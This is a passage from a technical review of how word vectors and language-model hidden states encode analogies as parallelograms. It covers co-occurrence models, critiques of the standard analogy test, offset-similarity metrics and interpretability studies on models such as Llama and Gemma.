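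to emerge. With ε = 10⁻⁶, a direction with λ = 100 emerges at 0.18 and one with λ = 10 at 1.6, almost nine times as late. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as choosing a smaller d, because both leave out the weaker directions. The authors derived this order for their simplified model, with one step that they describe as not yet rigorous. In real skip-gram training, they observed similar stages with some mixing between directions.

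They compared several ways of making 200-dimensional vectors from two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| Vectors | Accuracy on Google analogies |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 68.0% |
| Simplified skip-gram | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI with negative cells set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

The last row is a problem for the attribute model, in which PMI is the ideal table. In practice, rare and missing pairs have extremely negative PMI values, and least squares uses most of its limited capacity to fit them. M* avoids this, but the analogy is no longer exact. In the four-word example, the value of king − man + woman − queen in queen's column is −0.14 for M*, compared with 0 for PMI and −1 for raw ratios. If skip-gram behaves more like the factorisation of M*, its parallelograms would be slightly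 inexact even if attributes were perfectly independent and the counts had no noise.

The directions that training finds also don't correspond neatly to single attributes. The first three in the Wikipedia vectors correspond to biography, government and geography, but by the hundredth the nearest words have no obvious theme. A relation such as went : going depends mostly on a few strong directions, many related to history or change over time. This doesn't contradict the model, which still produces parallelograms when directions blend several attributes, but it means individual eigenvectors can't simply be read as attributes.

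Karkada and colleagues (2025) also compared the offsets within a relation, about 30 at a time, with a standard random-matrix model in which every offset is a common vector plus independent noise. The fit was close, and the strongest direction was almost the same as the mean offset. As d increased, the common part first grew relative to the noise and then shrank.

Accuracy didn't always fall when noise became dominant. Extra dimensions also move words apart, so Tokyo can remain the nearest word to Japan + Paris − France even as its distance from that point grows. Higher accuracy with more dimensions therefore doesn't imply more exact parallelograms.

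### Attributes that vary along a line or circle

Some attributes have more than two values. The parallelogram argument still holds for them if both pairs make the same change between the same two values. But people also recognise analogies such as January : February and July : August, where the two pairs have different values.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines months, years and places. On Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. A co-occurrence table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors. The two strongest complete one cycle a year, so they place the months on a circle, and weaker ones complete more cycles. Years have no such cycle and lie along an open curve.

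On the circle, the step to the next month changes direction each time. If January is at 0°, February at 30° and July at 180°, adding February − January to July gives a point at about 156°, which is close to June at 150° and far from the expected answer, August, at 210°. The exact parallelogram is January : February :: August : July, with the second pair in reverse order. Perfectly regular statistics therefore produce the wrong answer here, and an exact parallelogram need not match the analogy a person would draw. Faster waves change the position of the target, but they don't make the step the same for every month.

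The circle is as robust as the binary analogies. Karkada and colleagues (2026) replaced all co-occurrences between months with the rates expected by chance, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in the right order. They also built vectors from a table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and these also recovered the circle. The number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help, since they are not seasonal. As with king and queen, the missing information came from co-occurrences with other words.

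We can combine the binary and seasonal models by multiplying their factors. PMI is then the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, which occupy separate directions. Changing a binary attribute adds the same offset regardless of the word's season, so the same set of vectors can contain exact parallelograms and circles.

### Where the attributes fail

A word with several senses does not fit the sum, because its counts are averaged over those senses and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose "hive" occurs near "queen" at 0.25 times the chance rate when "queen" means a monarch and at 50 times when it means a bee. If one use in ten means the bee, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 50 ≈ 5.2. The PMI rises from −1.39 to 1.65, an error of about 3 in the "hive" column. Karkada and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with "May", which is also a verb,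 and left it out when calculating the directions for the circle in their Wikipedia vectors.

Attributes can also form hierarchies, in which some apply only to certain kinds of word. Sex, for example, applies to animals but not to chairs. In an appendix, Korchinski and colleagues allow each attribute a third, neutral value for words to which it doesn't apply, and find that the main directions remain. This doesn't explain how one attribute comes to depend on another, and they leave hierarchies to future work.

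Interactions between attributes can disrupt the parallelogram more directly. Suppose being both royal and female affects a word's neighbours beyond the separate effects of the two attributes. In the four-word example, let this interaction add 0.1 to the PMI of two words with the same value of royal × female, and subtract 0.1 from the PMI of any other pair. Every column then has a residual of magnitude 0.4, while the entries of the woman − man offset are between 0.9 and 1.3.

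A larger vocabulary doesn't reduce this error. An interaction has the same pattern throughout the table, so it doesn't average out like random noise, which differs from one neighbour to the next. Its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, as the attributes' eigenvalues do, so training can learn it as a separate direction. More text would make the residual easier to measure but wouldn't reduce it.

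The model also leaves open which relations count as attributes. Skip-gram does badly on the lexicographic relations in BATS, such as clean : dirty. These pairs may not share a single attribute change, or the attribute may be weak, or it may interact with others. Each explanation is plausible, but the model doesn't predict which relations will fail unless someone first measures the attributes and their strengths independently of the analogy scores.

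## The case that analogy scores overstate parallel structure

The ratio, paraphrase and attribute accounts all try to explain why word vectors form near-parallelograms. The usual evidence for these near-parallelograms is a high score on the standard analogy test, but critics point out that the test can return the right answer even when the offsets are far from parallel. The test excludes king, man and woman as answers, and queen may already be the closest remaining word to king, in which case adding any of many different offsets to king would give queen.

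### Word similarity in the analogy score

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the test without an offset. If all word vectors have length 1, the word x closest in angle to a\* − a + b is the one with the highest value of

$$\cos(x,b)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,a^*)$$

This sum is the dot product of x with the target, and the target's length is the same for every candidate. So a word scores high if it is similar to king and woman but not to man.

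One large similarity can decide the answer to an analogy. For London : England :: Baghdad : ?, skip-gram vectors returned Mosul, a city in Iraq, instead of Iraq.

| Candidate | With England | With London | With Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 |
| Iraq | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 |

When the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" is solved by adding the offset England − London to Baghdad, the answer is Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq scores 0.034 higher than Mosul on the offset, but Mosul scores 0.124 higher on similarity to Baghdad. In analogies where the right answer is also the word most similar to the one the offset is added to, the same imbalance gives a correct answer even if the offset contributes almost nothing.

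Levy and Goldberg then scored candidates by direction alone, choosing the x for which x − b is most nearly parallel to a\* − a. They used 600-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They also tried a third rule, which multiplies the two similarities that should be high and divides by the one that should be low:

$$\frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,a^*)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

| Rule | Grammatical set | Google set | SemEval |
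|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 53.98% | 62.70% | 38.49% |
| Offset direction only | 9.26% | 14.51% | 44.77% |
| Multiplied similarities | 59.09% | 66.72% | 38.67% |

The SemEval task is to rate how well each word pair in a given list fits a relation, for example how well wife : ring matches king : crown. Comparing direction alone works best there because the candidate words are already related. Levy and Goldberg explain that in a search of the whole vocabulary, direction alone tends to find words that are female but not royal.

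The drop to 14.51% shows that most of the standard score depends on similarity as well as direction. Offsets could still share a clear common direction and fail this test, because the right answer had to have a more parallel offset than every other word in the vocabulary.

The multiplied rule gives the best scores on both analogy sets, and it scores Iraq above Mosul, 0.736 to 0.691. But it has no target point and therefore no parallelogram, so its success is evidence about similarities between words but provides little evidence about offsets.

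The mistakes are also consistent with this. On verb questions, the vectors were over ten times as likely to return the right verb in the wrong form as the wrong verb in the right form. Similarity to b was enough to find the verb, but the offset was often too weak to change its form.

### Solving analogies without the example pair

If accuracy depends on the offset, removing the offset should lower it sharply. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen compared the standard test with two simpler rules on the Google set. One ignores a and picks the word closest to a\* + b. The other ignores the example pair and picks the nearest neighbour of b. He used three sets of skip-gram vectors, trained with windows of 2, 5 and 10 words on either side.

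| Rule | Window 2 | Window 5 | Window 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Closest to a\* + b | 12% | 31% | 32% |
| Closest to b | 11% | 24% | 25% |

With a window of 5, just choosing the nearest neighbour of b gets 24 of the 60 points. For plurals, this gave the right answer 70% of the time. Even moving in the opposite direction, from b towards b − (a\* − a), gave the right plural 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore shows mainly that a noun's singular and plural forms are close together.

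The standard test beat both simpler rules on every relation, so the offset contributes something. It contributed most for the vectors with the lowest overall score. Someone choosing among the three sets by analogy accuracy would have rejected the set with the best evidence for consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions, so that debug : debugging :: scream : ? became debugging : debug :: screaming : ?. Reversal changes the sign of the residual but not its length or the cosine between the offsets. If accuracy measured how parallel the offsets are, it would stay the same. Instead, it fell by 11 percentage points on average. For common capitals it fell from 90% to 53%, and for American cities and states from 69% to 17%. The last case is partly unfair, since a state has many cities and only one counts as correct. But across relations, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72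 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour score, so much of the difference comes from the words around the answer.

### Allowing the input words

When Linzen allowed the three input words as answers, the closest word to the target was b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%. He grants that a person solving the puzzle would also rule out the input words, but he objects that a rule built into the solver can't count as evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

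Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, repeated the comparison with GloVe vectors of different lengths on the Google set.

| Dimensions | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24% | 30.43% |
| 100 | 63.19% | 33.47% |
| 300 | 71.85% | 19.42% |

Between 100 and 300 dimensions, the standard score rises by almost nine points, while the score when input words are allowed as answers falls by fourteen. The attribute model predicts this kind of difference, because extra dimensions make the offsets noisier but also move the words farther apart. Someone who looked only at the standard score would wrongly conclude that the parallelograms were getting tighter.

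Excluding the input words from the possible answers can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?. The answer is white, which the standard test excludes. Several BATS relations have such questions, including colours, languages and the young of animals.

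### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

Rogers and colleagues sorted the 98,000 BATS questions by the cosine between b and its correct answer b\*. For Google's pretrained word2vec vectors, with neighbouring groups merged at both ends, the results were:

| Cosine between b and b\* | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 17% | 6% |
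| 0.5–0.6 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 18% | 58% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10% | 78% |
| Above 0.8 | 2% | 84% |

More than half of the questions have a cosine below 0.5, and about 3% of those are solved. GloVe vectors show the same trend, though it is less steep.

The table is strong evidence that the test depends on similarity, but it doesn't show how parallel the offsets are. For unit vectors, an offset is 1.18 long when the cosine within the pair is 0.3, and 0.63 long when it is 0.8. If the offsets were equally parallel in both cases, the residual would be about half as long for the more similar pairs, and their analogies would be easier to solve. Accuracy would therefore rise with similarity even if every relation were equally regular.

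A smaller experiment in the same paper addresses that question more directly. Rogers and colleagues kept marry : remarry as the second pair and changed only the example pair. With apply : reapply, GloVe returned remarry. With nine other examples, such as tell : retell and adjust : readjust, it returned betrothed, marrying, marries, eloped or fiancée. The similarity between marry and remarry was the same every time, so the offsets of the example pairs must differ enough to change the answer. The margin was sometimes small. With invest : reinvest, the cosine with the target was 0.59 for marries and 0.57 for remarry.

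They doubt that more text would remove these differences. The prefix re- means that an action is repeated, so words like "again" should appear more often around verbs that have it, but there is no reason for the increase to be the same for every verb. In the attribute model, repetition would interact with the verb's meaning, and more text would not average out that interaction.

A method that uses no offsets also does better than the standard test. LRCos, which Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka proposed in 2016, trains a classifier to recognise the class of the answer, such as words for women, and multiplies the classifier's score by each word's similarity to b. On BATS with GloVe vectors, Rogers and colleagues measured 44.3% for LRCos and 26.1% for the standard test. With input words allowed, LRCos scored 44.7% and the standard test 6.0%. The comparison favours LRCos, which learns from the other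 pairs in the relation, while the standard test uses only one. The result still shows that the vectors can contain the information needed for an analogy without forming a parallelogram.

### Measuring parallelism directly

Khalife, Liberti and Vazirgiannis (2019), in *Geometry and analogies*, skipped the search for the nearest word and checked the parallelogram itself. They accepted four words as an analogy if

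$$\lVert (d-c)-(b-a)\rVert\le\tau\,\max\big(\lVert b-a\rVert,\lVert d-c\rVert\big)$$

with τ set to 0.1 or 0.2. In other words, the residual could be at most 10% or 20% as long as the longer offset. They applied this rule to known analogies, using word2vec, GloVe and fastText vectors reduced to between 2 and 300 dimensions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of analogies that a rule finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

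In two dimensions with τ = 0.2, the scores were 5.17% for word2vec, 12.93% for GloVe and 4.92% for fastText. In 20 or more dimensions, every score was 0.00%.

The threshold is very strict. A residual of at most 20% requires the offsets to be within about 11.5° of each other, or a cosine of at least 0.98. The zeros show that tight parallelograms are not common in these vectors, but the offsets may still share a weaker common direction, because a relation whose offsets have an average cosine of 0.5 would also score zero.

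Khalife and colleagues also built new vectors in which each relation had a single fixed offset, except where there were conflicts, such as two countries sharing a currency. Text classification was about as accurate with the new vectors as with the old ones, which the team takes as a sign that parallel offsets don't matter for such tasks. But the word2vec scores were identical to the second decimal on all three text collections, which may mean that the altered words hardly influenced the classification.

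A more lenient measure still gives low values. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues, 2020) averaged the cosines between BATS offsets in 19 sets of pretrained vectors. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so the offsets were much closer to perpendicular than to parallel. These figures are lower than those Fournier's group found for word2vec. One possible reason is that Kennedy and colleagues kept several correct answers for the same word, while Fournier's group kept only the first.

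Published pictures of word vectors often show neat parallel lines from countries to capitals. These pictures usually come from principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. Schluter points out that if countries form one cluster and capitals another, the line between the clusters is likely to lie close to the plane of the picture. The lines from countries to capitals then all cross the page in roughly the same direction, and they would do so even if each country were joined to the wrong capital.

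She also argues more generally that any analogies in skip-gram's vectors arise more or less by chance, since skip-gram only learns to place words with similar neighbours together. For example, swapping the vectors for Dane and Frenchman wouldn't change the average similarity among words for nationalities, but Danish : Dane would no longer match French : Frenchman.

The example shows that a good score for word similarity doesn't guarantee analogies, but the conclusion about skip-gram goes too far. Training also fits each word vector to the context vectors of its neighbours. After the swap, the vector for Dane would have a high dot product with the context vector for Paris and a low one with the context vector for Copenhagen, so the training objective would get worse even if the average similarity score stayed the same.

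### Splitting the score into three parts

Fournier and colleagues worked out how much each kind of similarity contributes to the score of the correct answer. Write $o_a=a^*-a$ and $o_b=b^*-b$ for the two offsets. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score is

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^*=b\cdot b^*+o_a\cdot b^*=b\cdot b^*+o_a\cdot o_b+o_a\cdot b$$

The last step replaces b\* with $b+o_b$. The first term, $b\cdot b^*$, is the similarity within the pair, for instance between king and queen. The second, $o_a\cdot o_b$, is the similarity between the offsets, which the test is supposed to measure. The remaining term, $o_a\cdot b$, does not involve b\*, so it is the same for every candidate.

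When the terms were averaged for each BATS relation, using Google's pretrained word2vec vectors, within-pair similarity was large compared with the other two terms. The offset term was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than within-pair similarity.

For example, suppose all word vectors have length 1 and the cosine between king and queen is 0.6. Their offset then has length √0.8 ≈ 0.89. If woman − man has the same length and the cosine between the two offsets is 0.295, the average for inflections, the offset term is 0.8 × 0.295 ≈ 0.24. Without the remainder, the score for queen is 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84.

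King scores 1 because its similarity to itself is 1 and its offset from itself is zero. When the offsets have equal length and a cosine below 0.5, king wins unless the test excludes it.

A word whose cosine with king is only 0.4 needs an offset term of at least 0.44 to outscore queen, so its offset from king must have a cosine of about 0.45 with woman − man. Its offset has to be more closely parallel than queen's to make up for the word's lower similarity to king. Levy and Goldberg removed this requirement when they scored direction alone, so any word whose offset had a cosine above 0.295 could rank first.

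Rogers et al. and Schluter had suggested that the test keeps returning b because a\* − a is very short and hardly moves the target. Fournier et al. reject this explanation because offsets in the vectors they measured were about as long as the word vectors. The target therefore moves far from b, but mostly in directions that lead to no word, and b remains the closest word in angle.

### Clusters without correct pairs

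Even a direct measure of offset similarity can overstate parallel structure. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, every offset from a country to a capital contains the difference between the two cluster centres. Beijing − France then has a positive cosine with Paris − China, although both pairs match a country with the wrong capital. A consistent direction from countries to capitals therefore shows only that the vectors separate the two classes. To encode *capital of*, the direction must also lead from France to a point nearer Paris than Beijing.

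Fournier and colleagues therefore define two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets in one relation. For N offsets, each scaled to length 1,

$$\mathrm{OCS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}o_i\cdot o_j$$

The pairing consistency score is the probability that the cosine between two randomly chosen true offsets is higher than the cosine between two randomly chosen shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. The shuffled offsets are made by keeping the first word of each pair and shuffling the second words so that no true pair remains. The score is 1 if every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 if correct pairing makes no difference.

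The results for word2vec, averaged over ten relations of each type, were:

| Relations | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Accuracy, inputs excluded | Accuracy, inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | .295 | .111 | .851 | .686 | .099 |
| Derivational | .156 | .088 | .679 | .158 | .005 |
| Encyclopaedic | .198 | .170 | .559 | .198 | .203 (doubtful) |
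| Lexicographic | .031 | .015 | .539 | .063 | .006 |

Shuffling the pairs cuts the average cosine from .295 to .111 for inflections, but only from .198 to .170 for encyclopaedic relations. Most of the apparent regularity in encyclopaedic relations therefore comes from the classes the words belong to, not from the correct pairing. Their offsets are more parallel than those of derivations and their accuracy on the standard test is higher, yet their pairing consistency is lower. Fournier and colleagues think this clustering by class probably inflates the analogy scores on encyclopaedic relations.

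Word2vec's encyclopaedic accuracy rises slightly when the input words are allowed as answers. This is possible, because questions like snow : white :: sugar : ? can only be solved that way. But GloVe's encyclopaedic accuracy falls from .281 to .122 under the same change, and word2vec's accuracy with inputs excluded is identical to the concentration score, .198, which could be a copying error. The two word2vec accuracies are too uncertain to support a claim that encyclopaedic analogies remain as solvable when input words are allowed.

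### What an average cosine of .295 means

A cosine of .295 corresponds to an angle of about 73°, so two inflectional offsets from the same relation, such as walked − walk and jumped − jump, are typically closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

The picture looks better if we compare each offset with the average direction of the whole relation. Let $o_1,\dots,o_N$ be the offsets, each scaled to length 1, and let m be their mean. The average direction is m divided by its own length, so the average cosine between an offset and this direction is

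$$\frac1N\sum_i o_i\cdot\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{m\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\lVert m\rVert$$

To find the length of m, square it and expand. The sum contains N products of an offset with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) products of two different offsets, whose average is the concentration score:

$$\lVert m\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\big(N+N(N-1)\,\mathrm{OCS}\big)=\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{OCS}$$

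With 50 pairs and a concentration score of .295, this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.295 ≈ 0.309, and its square root is about 0.56. A typical inflectional offset is therefore about 56° from the average direction.

Part of the improvement is automatic, because the mean includes the offset being compared with it. Even fifty offsets with no common direction would have an average cosine of √0.02 ≈ 0.14 with their mean. Comparing each offset with the mean of the other 49 removes this effect, and gives a cosine of about 0.53 for inflections and zero for unrelated offsets. So the common direction is real, but it accounts for less than a third of an offset's squared length, and the rest is specific to the word pair.

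The same formula gives average cosines of 0.46 for encyclopaedic relations, 0.42 for derivations and 0.22 for lexicographic relations. Shuffled inflectional pairs would reach 0.36, so a single average direction can look quite convincing even when every pair is mismatched.

### The regularity that remains

Fournier and colleagues want researchers to stop using the standard test, but they don't conclude that the regularities are an illusion. A pairing consistency of .851 for inflectional relations means that offsets from true pairs have a higher cosine similarity than offsets from shuffled pairs about 85% of the time. Similarity within pairs can't produce this result by itself, because the score compares only the directions of offsets. Clusters can't produce it either, because shuffling leaves both clusters intact. When they applied the score to word pairs that were already shuffled, it was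 .500 for every type of relation.

The score measures how reliably pairing matters, not how parallel the offsets are. Two sets of cosines centred on 0.02 and 0.01 could be perfectly separable if neither varied much. For inflections, the two scores together describe a weak but dependable regularity. For lexicographic relations, both the cosines and the effect of pairing are close to chance on average, although one or two of the ten relations may do better. A year later, Fournier and Dunbar described embeddings as "(weakly)" encoding regularities as directions, in the same paper where they reject the paraphrase explanation.

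The standard test can also understate regularity. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, has a pairing consistency of .924 on inflections, higher than word2vec's. Yet its accuracy on the standard test is .360, compared with .686 for word2vec.

Low cosines might also mean that an offset is the wrong way to describe a relation. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) represents relations as orthogonal transformations, such as rotations, instead of fixed offsets. A rotation would suit the circle of months, where a 30° turn always leads to the next month.

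Under another proposal, relations are still offsets, but the offsets are parallel only within a subspace specific to the relation. Suppose two offsets are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Their cosine is only 0.2, but their first coordinates are identical. If that coordinate represented past tense, the relation would be perfectly regular along it, and the other coordinates would represent whatever else changes between walk and walked or jump and jumped.

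It is easy to find a subspace in which the offsets of known word pairs agree. For any 50 linearly independent offsets $o_i$ in 300 dimensions, there is a vector $u$ with $u\cdot o_i=1$ for all of them, because this imposes only 50 equations on 300 unknowns. All 50 offsets then have exactly the same component along $u$. The same argument works for randomly shuffled pairs. A subspace chosen to fit known pairs is therefore evidence of regularity only if it also fits pairs that weren't used to choose it.

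Kennedy and colleagues tested a closely related idea. For each relation, they found the flat boundary that best separates the second words from the first words and their neighbours, then moved from b at right angles to that boundary. They trained on all pairs but one and predicted the one left out, with input words allowed as answers. On Google's skip-gram vectors, their method had an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.35 for adding the average offset. It was also the best of six methods on all 19 sets of vectors. Part of its lead over the average offset came from an added classifier for the target class, but it still came first when none of the methods used classifiers.

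So a useful direction exists even where the raw offsets are nearly perpendicular. But the boundary between countries and capitals depends only on which words belong to each group, so shuffling the capitals among the countries would not move it. The direction can move the vector for France towards the capitals in general, and the similarity between France and Paris then identifies the right one.

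## Analogies in the vectors of language models

Skip-gram gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, so "queen" has one vector for both the monarch and the bee. Language models such as Llama and Gemma have three kinds of vector. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed input vector for each. Each layer then changes that vector using information from earlier tokens, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the last token's final hidden state with the output vector of every token in its vocabulary.

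Input and output vectors correspond roughly to skip-gram's word and context vectors, though some models, including Gemma, use a single table for both. Hidden states have no equivalent in skip-gram. Whether the hidden states of four words form a near-parallelogram can depend on the layer and the preceding text.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each high-level concept, such as sex or tense, by a direction in its vector space. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalized the idea in a 2023 paper named after it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives a strict version, in which a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

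In the strict version, changing one concept always adds the same vector, so analogies form exact parallelograms. If a concept fixes only the direction of the change, not its length, an analogy can form a trapezoid. Recent studies mostly report retrieval scores or cosines, so readers usually have to work out the length of the residual from other numbers.

### Arithmetic on hidden states

The hidden state for "Athens" must encode spelling, grammar and information that helps predict the next word, as well as geography. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this extra information obscures the parallelogram, and tested this on Llama-2-7b. They used attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Feucht's group had already found two useful kinds in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025):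 token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, and concept induction heads, which copy word meanings.

Each head multiplies a hidden state by a fixed matrix before passing it on. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of the top 80 concept heads to get a matrix L, and did the same for the top 80 token heads. They put every word in a task after the same phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the hidden state of the word's last token. Then they checked whether L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) was closer to L(Beijing) than to any other word in the task.

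The concept matrix raised accuracy from 47% on raw hidden states to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five worked examples. The token matrix did better on changes of spelling, such as code : coding. Either matrix worked for plural nouns, but only the token matrix worked for plural verbs, perhaps because a plural verb agrees with its subject without adding meaning. Accuracy on currencies fell sharply without the opening phrase, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that a word like "real" is hard to recognise as a currency on its own.

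Because L is linear, the new residual is L times the old one. L, the sum of the 80 matrices, has full rank, so it sends no nonzero vector to zero, and an inexact parallelogram stays inexact. But L can shrink some directions relative to others. For example, dividing the last two coordinates of the offsets (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) by 10 raises their cosine from 0.2 to 0.96. Feucht and colleagues also reduced L to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096, and accuracy held up. Since they had chosen the heads for copying rather than for solving analogies, this result is better evidence than one from a subspace fitted to known word pairs.

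The study measures only retrieval. Its test is stricter than the standard one in that it kept the input words among the candidates, and many of the wrong answers were input words. With the input words allowed, an answer can be right by Euclidean distance only if the residual is shorter than the offset. But the test is also much easier in that the candidates were only the words in the same task. The currency task, with 30 countries, has at most 60 candidates, while the usual test has 100,000 or more.

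Feucht and colleagues compared their matrices with random guessing and with the sum of all the heads, but not with mismatched example pairs. Some of the gain could therefore come from clearer separation between capitals and countries rather than more consistent offsets between matching pairs.

They didn't expect opposites to work with any of the matrices. The same offset would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and from "impossible" to "possible", so it would equal its own negative. Only the zero vector equals its own negative, so the two words would need the same vector.

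### The same change in different contexts

Adding up one vector per concept loses their order. The vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum whether the sequence is 2, 1, 7 or 2, 7, 1. Zhang and McCoy therefore use tensor product representations, which tie each item (the "filler") to its position (the "role"). Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector f by every entry of the role's vector r gives a small table. The tables for all the positions are added together, and a linear map turns the total into a hidden state:

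$$h(x)=W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_s f_{x,s}\,r_s^{\top}\Big)+b$$

Here vec writes the table out as one long list. If two sequences differ only in having 5 or 1 in second place, everything else cancels:

$$h(2,5,7)-h(2,1,7)=W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_5-f_1)\,r_2^{\top}\big)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the 2 or the 7, so the offset between 3, 5, 0 and 3, 1, 0 is the same, and the four sequences form an exact parallelogram. This is close to the attribute model of co-occurrence, with positions as the attributes. Six positions with 20 possible items each give 64 million sequences, but their vectors span at most 1 + 6 × 19 = 115 dimensions.

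Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse such six-item sequences, then tested each network on 1,000 analogies. The vector closest to the target was the right one in 99.2% of cases, with the input sequences allowed as answers. The candidates were the sequences in the test questions, so there were at most 4,000 for each network.

This is again a retrieval score, but the fit of the formula gives some idea of the size of the residual. On average, the formula accounted for 94% of the variance in the hidden states. If the errors for the four sequences are unrelated and every position contributes equally, the residual for a change at two positions would be about 0.56 times as long as the offset. The correct sequence would then rank above the input sequence nearly every time, but the relation would be far from exact.

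They also tested sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They used three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three embedding models, which are trained to represent a whole text as one vector. For the language models, they took the last layer's hidden state at the full stop. The formula accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the embedding models but only 64% to 74% in the language models, where residuals may therefore be larger. Offsets computed from the formula solved the analogies at least as well as ordinary vector arithmetic.

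Zhang and McCoy also measured the direction of offsets in ModernBERT, one of the embedding models. The offsets of matching sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.89, so if their lengths were equal, the residual would be 0.47 times as long as the offset. This cosine is much higher than the 0.295 for inflections in word2vec, but the two measure different things. Swapping doctor for lawyer in two different sentences repeats the same change of word, whereas man : woman and king : queen contain different words and share only a relation. The study is therefore good evidence that a substitution has a similar effect in different contexts, but provides little evidence about whether different word pairs share an offset.

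Another experiment tested whether the models use these offsets. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one from another prompt and measures how much the model's answer changes. Zhang and McCoy constructed the other prompt's hidden state by adding the offset that their formula predicted, instead of running the prompt. The effects of the two methods had a correlation above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three language models. Some of this agreement is expected, because most positions have little effect at any given layer. Still, the approximate offset was apparently close enough to the real change to have a similar effect on the later layers.

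### A relation learned as an added vector

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tracked how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned a relation. Their transformer had a single layer with one attention head. Its training data described two categories of ten made-up entities each. Every entity had a counterpart in the other category, and the relations within the two categories were the same. A special token f stood for "the counterpart of", and the network had to name counterparts that were not stated in its training data.

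The network first memorised its training facts, then learned to chain two relations, and later found the unseen counterparts. This last step never happened with 100 kinds of relation instead of the usual 10,000, and it was more likely with vectors of 128 or 256 dimensions than with vectors of 64 or 512.

In the trained network, the source entity plus f gave approximately the target entity. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with the cosine

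$$\cos(h'_t-h_s,\;h_f)$$

where $h_s$ and $h_f$ are the input vectors of the source and of f, and $h'_t$ is the output vector of the target. The cosine rose together with accuracy. This is a measure of direction, and the parallelogram it suggests is a mixed one, with two corners among the input vectors and two among the output vectors. King, man, woman and queen in skip-gram all come from the same set.

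They also tracked the sum of squared distances between counterparts, which they call Dirichlet energy. It fell before accuracy rose. But this energy measures how long the offsets are, not whether they match. Two counterpart pairs that both have the offset (10, 0) form a perfect parallelogram and have an energy of 200, while two pairs with the opposite offsets (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an energy of only 2.

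The distinction matters for Minegishi and colleagues' results on the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their prompts described two small categories and asked for a missing counterpart. In the later layers, the distance between counterparts fell as the probability of the right answer rose, and two-dimensional plots showed the categories lining up. They interpret this as the same mechanism unfolding across layers instead of training steps. They may be right, but for Gemma they report distances and probabilities, not the cosine between offsets, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

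### Similar arrangements without parallel offsets

Two groups of word vectors can have the same internal arrangement even if their offsets point in unrelated directions, because rotating a whole group changes every offset in it but not the angles between them. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this weaker kind of agreement.

For each concept, they averaged Gemma-2-2B's hidden states over texts that expressed it, subtracted the average over texts that did not, and scaled the result to length 1. They then measured the angle between each pair of offsets within one domain, where an offset runs from one concept to another, such as from icy water to boiling water. They did the same for a second domain, with offsets such as 1 °C to 100 °C, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of angles. For the baseline, they shuffled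 how the concepts in the two domains were matched.

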